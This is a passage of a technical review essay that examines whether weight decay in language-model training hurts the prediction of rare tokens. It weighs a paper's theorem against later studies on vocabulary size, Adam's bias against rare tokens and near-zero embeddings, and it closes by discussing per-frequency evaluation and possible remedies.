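The penalty on the category's average therefore grows with the number of types in the category, regardless of how often they occur. If the averages have the same length, the penalty for a category of 10,000 surnames is a thousand times that for a category of ten articles. Large categories tend to consist mostly of rare words, so weight decay could weaken the model's tendency to predict any surname. In all 24 of Abrahao's comparisons, categories with more types tended to have shorter average output weights. The models were trained with AdamW, and Abrahao did not train any without weight decay, so the cause is uncertain. The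 study also did not measure the loss on rare tokens.

Uncertainty also makes it more plausible that the harm goes unnoticed. In the worked example, the average loss rises sixfold, which is easy to notice. But if each position also carried 2.5 nats of unavoidable loss, roughly the level that Bergsma and colleagues reached on web text, and the two losses simply added up, the average would rise from 2.52 to 2.59, or 3%. The balanced loss would still rise by 0.57 nats.

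### Does the theorem rule out poor training?

Pinto and colleagues anticipate the objection that their models did badly on rare tokens because they were poorly trained. They reply that the theorem concerns global minima, where training is optimal, and conclude that the observed effect comes from "a fundamental issue" in next-token prediction.

The theorem shows that weight decay can harm rare tokens even when training succeeds. Training is also unlikely to get stuck in the simplified model. Hong and Ling proved that, in their version, every local minimum is a global one if the width exceeds the number of classes, but they caution that the loss landscape of a real network is "inherently different".

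The film-review models may not have been near such a minimum. Even at λ = 1.0, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about 22%, so training probably ended before the loss and the decay reached a balance. The results without weight decay also point to another cause of the gap between common and rare tokens. The corrected formula predicts that every token's loss approaches zero as λ does, which would close the gap, but in the experiments the balanced loss was already above the average at λ = 0. The theorem cannot explain that difference, though unfinished training or ambiguous openings of reviews could.

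The increase in the gap with λ matches the theorem's prediction, but slower memorization of rare tokens would produce the same pattern. Longer runs at the same settings could distinguish the two explanations, because a gap caused by slow learning should shrink as training continues, while a gap present at the optimum should remain.

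## Later evidence and what it means for evaluation

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each bear on part of the paper's claim, but none measured held-out loss on rare tokens at several strengths of weight decay, which a full test would need.

### A better average with worse rare words

In the film-review results, the average loss and the token-balanced loss rose together, so a developer using either one would have chosen the same λ. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, by Woojin Chung and Jeonghoon Kim, reports a case where the losses on common and rare words moved in opposite directions on held-out text. Chung and Kim cite Pinto and colleagues, but they varied the vocabulary size and kept λ at 0.1 throughout. Their results are evidence that an average can miss opposite changes in common and rare words, but they don't show how weight decay affects either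 group.

They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that hold one vector per token), on about 7.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The vocabulary ranged from 24,000 to 196,000 distinct tokens, with five seeds for each vocabulary size. To compare vocabularies fairly, they measured loss per word. When a tokenizer split a word into pieces, they added up the losses of the pieces.

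| | 24,000 types | 196,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.179 | 3.136 |
| Loss on the 2,500 most common words | 4.074 | 3.977 |
| Average benchmark score | 54.5% | 57% |

The loss on common words appears to count each distinct word equally, which would explain why it is higher than the overall average. The loss on rare words rose as the vocabulary grew, but the overall average still improved because the 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of the text.

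The smallest vocabulary already had a single token for nearly all of those common words. Enlarging the vocabulary mostly added tokens for rare words, which smaller vocabularies split into frequent pieces. The model has to learn a separate vector for each new token from few examples.

Chung and Kim also tested whether models benefit from unequal token frequencies. Common tokens tend to develop longer vectors, which raise their scores. When Chung and Kim forced all token vectors to have length one, the loss on common words rose, the average loss rose with it, and benchmark scores fell. They conclude that emphasizing rare and common tokens equally harms performance. The test supports a narrower claim, that models use vector length to predict common words well. Another way of helping rare tokens might not do the same harm.

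The benchmark scores aren't much better than the average loss at revealing harm to rare words, because the same common words dominate both. Machine translation seems to be an exception, since Zouhar and colleagues had earlier found that more unequal token frequencies went with worse translations. Chung and Kim suggest that this is because common words in one language are often rare in the other, and because the usual translation score drops with every missing sequence of words, but they did not test this explanation.

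They found a milder pattern in published models. From the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one, loss fell by 0.46 nats on common words and 0.06 on rare words. For two OLMo-2 models of similar sizes, the reductions were 0.40 and 0.08. The larger models did not get worse at rare words, but a developer who tracked only average loss would not see how little they had improved. The "rare" words were fairly ordinary, since each occurs at least 10,000 times in a trillion-word corpus.

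Weight decay could produce a similar split if it improved the average on held-out text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that it often does. They varied λ from 0 to 10 in models of up to 4 billion parameters, each trained on its text once. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the best λ for held-out loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, whereas the best value in the film-review table was zero.

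A developer who went by the average results in these runs would therefore choose five to ten times the usual weight decay. If "The Fair Language Model Paradox" is right, a model could get worse at predicting rare tokens while its average improved. Han and colleagues compared their models by average loss and task scores, so their results don't show whether this happened. Their runs would be a good place to check, because weight decay had far more time to act in them than in the film-review runs. At λ = 1.0, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 4% of its starting value in the shorter OLMo-2 runs, compared with 78% in the film-review runs.

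With 140 training tokens per parameter, the usual λ of 0.1 gave the lowest held-out loss, 2.609, against 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Yet the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, and 0.3 was best on six sets of reasoning problems. Before fine-tuning, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was lower with stronger weight decay, at 56% for λ = 1.0 against 61% for 0.1. Han and colleagues agree with Pinto and colleagues that the average loss is a poor guide for choosing λ, but their evidence favours more weight decay rather than less.

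### Is weight decay to blame?

Models can also underestimate rare tokens without weight decay. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces this bias to how Adam scales its updates. Training pushes a rare token's score down slightly each time another token comes next, and up a lot on the few occasions when the rare token does. Plain gradient descent adds up these pushes, which balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency.

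Adam divides each push by a running estimate of the size of recent pushes. The estimate is highest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward push most. As the estimate falls, the downward pushes grow.

Kar worked out the size of the bias for a token that appears at regular intervals, using RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. A setting called $\beta_2$ controls how slowly the estimate fades. Let $\kappa$ be the number of steps between appearances multiplied by $1-\beta_2$. When a fraction $s$ of the gap has passed, the fading estimate has made the downward push about $e^{\kappa s/2}$ times as large as it was at the start. The average of this factor over a long gap is

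$$\int_0^1 e^{\kappa s/2}\,ds=\frac{2}{\kappa}\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right).$$

The downward pushes are proportional to the token's probability, so the probability must fall by the same factor before the pushes balance. The token ends up with 77% of its proper probability when $\kappa$ is 1 and 22% when $\kappa$ is 5. In Kar's simulations, the bias at high $\kappa$ was even larger when tokens appeared at random intervals.

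Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text, whose true probabilities were known. The table's middle column gives the typical probability the model assigned to rare tokens, as a share of their frequency in the training text. The last column measures how far the model's predictions were from the true probabilities, so lower values are better.

| Optimizer | Share of proper probability | Distance from true probabilities |
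|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| AdamW, $\beta_2$ = 0.95, λ = 0.1 | 11% | 0.183 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |

AdamW's bias is smaller than Adam's, so weight decay slightly reduced the underestimation of rare tokens in this comparison. That is weak evidence against the paper, since Kar tried only one strength of decay on one artificial language. Kar also used a different measure, averaging a token's probability over all contexts, while Pinto and colleagues looked at positions where the token came next. A model that spreads its probability more evenly can do better on Kar's measure and worse on theirs.

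The same bias might explain part of the gap between common and rare tokens in the film-review models at λ = 0. A token that occurs once in the small review set appeared about once every 390 steps. That gives a $\kappa$ of about 20 if $\beta_2$ was 0.95, a common choice for language models, but only 0.4 if it was 0.999. In large-scale pretraining, where a batch contains millions of tokens, Kar expects $\kappa$ to exceed 1 only for extremely rare tokens.

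Weight decay does clearly affect tokens that never appear in training. Besides its output weights, each token has an input vector, which represents it when it appears in the input. Some models use the same numbers for both. If they are separate, the input vector of an unseen token gets no updates from the loss, and AdamW shrinks it at every step.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this in OLMoE, a model with public training text. The paper found 251 tokens with input vectors close to zero, none of which occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. All but one of these vectors had a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which fits the shrinkage expected at λ = 0.1 for a vector changed only by weight decay. Without weight decay, such a vector would have kept its starting length. Every token that occurred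 in the sample had an input vector of ordinary length, between 0.11 and 0.60.

The sample was about 0.007% of the 5.13 trillion tokens that OLMoE processed, so a token that appeared once in it probably occurred thousands of times in the full run. We therefore can't infer from this result what happens to a token that occurs only a handful of times in the whole training text.

It also concerns how a model reads tokens, whereas the paper is about how models predict them. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of 979 near-zero tokens from various models had output weights at least 0.3 times the typical length. Training keeps updating these weights even for tokens that never occur, but the model still has no examples from which to learn where those tokens belong.

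### Measuring loss by token frequency

Pinto and colleagues advise developers to evaluate models token by token. Chung and Kim's results give good reason to do so, whether or not Pinto and colleagues are right about weight decay. The most useful version would group tokens by their frequency in the training text and report the held-out loss for each group. For Han and colleagues' models, this would show whether raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 helped all tokens or helped common ones while hurting rare ones. It would also distinguish weaker memorization from weaker prediction, which the film-review losses could not do.

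This would take little extra computation, because a standard evaluation already calculates the loss at every position. But OpenAI still tracks its base models by average pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), a post on how well those models predict the company's own code.

Groups work better than individual tokens because the loss on a single occurrence is noisy. If losses vary with a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over 10,000 independent positions has a standard error of 0.03 nats. For a token that occurs twice, the standard error is about 2 nats, larger than almost any effect of weight decay that a developer would want to detect. For models with different tokenizers, it makes sense to group whole words, as Chung and Kim did. This also avoids scoring fragments such as "pilgr" separately.

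A single token-balanced loss is harder to justify. One occurrence of "pilgr" counts thousands of times as much as one occurrence of "the". A model that minimized this loss perfectly would not predict the true probabilities. After a context $x$, it would give token $v$ the probability

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{p(v\mid x)/n_v}{\sum_u p(u\mid x)/n_u},$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $n_v$ is the number of times the token occurs. Suppose "the" occurs 50,000 times and "pilgr" twice. After some phrase, the true probability is 50% for "the" and 0.01% for "pilgr". The balanced loss would then be lowest for a model that considered "pilgr" five times as likely as "the".

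The ordinary average does not have this problem. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that weighting all positions equally leads to the true probabilities with unlimited data.

Separate losses for each frequency group can also mislead a developer who looks only at the rare groups. A model could lower the loss on all of them by giving rare tokens more probability everywhere, including where they don't belong. The loss on common tokens would then rise, so the groups need to be considered together. Kar's comparison of predicted probability with actual frequency would also reveal the problem, because the predicted probability of rare tokens would exceed their actual frequency.

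### From rare tokens to disadvantaged groups

The "fair" in the paper's title refers to fairness between tokens. Pinto and colleagues did not measure how well their models handled any dialect, language or social group, and all their text came from English film reviews. To conclude that weight decay disadvantages a group of people, one would have to show that the group's writing contains more of the affected tokens and that the higher loss on those tokens makes the model less useful to the group.

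Token frequency is a poor stand-in for group membership. Many rare tokens are misspellings, chemical names or fragments that have nothing to do with a particular group, while a dialect may differ from the standard language mainly in how it combines common words. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and all three words are common. A model could predict such sentences badly without this showing in its loss on rare tokens.

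The link is stronger for languages that are scarce in the training text. The tokens that Liu and colleagues found to have near-zero input vectors include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. These models contain gated layers, which keep a running summary of the text and use the current token to control how much of that summary passes through. A near-zero input vector nearly closes the gates in successive layers, and during further training the gradient for that vector can become extremely large.

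Gradient clipping, the usual safeguard against large gradients, then fails. It calculates the overall size of the gradient, gets infinity, and divides every update by it, so the model learns nothing from that batch, and no error message appears. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model further on Telugu, this happened in about 20% of steps. None of the near-zero tokens occurred in their samples of English web text, so a developer working in English would probably not run into the problem.

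This is a disadvantage for people adapting models to Telugu, and weight decay is part of the cause. It differs from the harm the paper describes because it depends on tokens being absent from pretraining and on a particular kind of architecture. Ordinary transformers with near-zero input vectors trained normally, except when a token with such a vector came at the start of a text. A more direct test of the fairness claim would compare held-out loss on text from different language communities at several values of λ.

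### Remedies

Exempting the embeddings from weight decay is a more targeted remedy than lowering λ for the whole model. OLMo 2's developers did this for a different reason, to avoid the larger gradients that come with small embeddings. Liu and colleagues recommend the exemption as the default for new models because it keeps the input vectors of unseen tokens from shrinking. It is uncertain whether it would also improve the prediction of rare tokens, because weight decay would still apply to the layers that compute the representations.

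Switching off the decay comes too late for models that already have near-zero vectors. Liu and colleagues instead limited the gradients of the input vectors separately from those of the rest of the model. In their Telugu experiment, this kept any updates from being lost and lowered perplexity on held-out text from 13.44 to 13.04. In a similar experiment with Falcon-H1 and Mongolian, where the gradients were less extreme, perplexity fell only from 15.68 to 15.58.

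Changing the optimizer might help with the bias that Kar described. In Kar's small model, raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 nearly removed the bias and lowered the held-out loss from 3.60 to 3.54. Two variants of Adam that keep the scaling steadier did slightly better on held-out loss, at 3.50. Plain gradient descent with momentum did best, but this may not carry over to larger models. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, found that momentum gradient descent normally does much worse than Adam in pretraining. With very high learning rates and limits on extreme gradients, they reduced the difference in held-out loss to about 3.5% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

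Another approach is to change the tokenizer, which determines how many rare tokens there are. Chung and Kim discuss SuperBPE, a method that lets tokens extend across spaces, so that part of the vocabulary goes to common phrases instead of rare words. With a vocabulary of 200,000 types, the best SuperBPE version averaged 43.8 on benchmarks, against 39.8 for ordinary byte pair encoding. For the reasons above, we can learn little about rare words from those scores.

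Developers could also give some tokens more weight in training. Helm and colleagues did this while extending the context of Llama-3 8B from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. They gave more weight to tokens on which a long-context model and a short-context model disagreed, regardless of how frequent those tokens were, and gave the rest less weight or none. One version raised the score on a long-text benchmark from 44.4 to 46.5, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.4 to 60.2. Another version, which used the original model as the short-context model, scored 45.1 on the long-text benchmark without any loss on MMLU.

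Weighting by frequency would be riskier. Helm and colleagues warn that favouring tokens the model is uncertain about can overemphasise those that are simply hard or ambiguous, as many rare tokens are. Full balancing would also train the model towards the distorted probabilities in the "pilgr" example. A mild increase in the weight of rare tokens would distort the probabilities less, and measuring the loss for each frequency group would show whether the gain on rare tokens justified worse predictions of common ones.
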